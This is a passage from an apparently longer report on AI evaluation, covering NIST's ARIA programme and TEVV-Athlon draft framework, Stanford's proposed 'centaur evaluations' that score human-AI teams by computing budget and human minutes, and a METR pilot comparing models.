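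ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. It is still active, and NIST lists a manual, dated September 18, 2026, for planning ARIA-style evaluations. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a related draft, describes a four-stage method for organizations to design their own tests. NIST took comments on the draft until October 6.

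Researchers at Stanford want benchmarks themselves to include people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI do a task together. The evaluator specifies who takes part, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. For a model *i*, the score is

*Y* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*),

where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the minutes of human time. Setting *K* to zero gives the human-alone score, and setting *L* to zero gives the AI-alone score. The evaluator can also calculate how much each extra minute of human time adds. METR's November pilot fits this scheme, since it found that 4.4 hours of human time with one model achieved as much as eight hours with another.

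An emergency department could use such a measure to decide whether a doctor should spend one minute or five on each piece of advice. But the task limits what the score can show, and a centaur evaluation on exam questions would still not measure what happens to patients. Stanford suggests using paid online workers, competitions between human-AI teams, or randomized comparisons of models in people's normal work. The last is closest to the continuous randomization described above. The lab says its own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.
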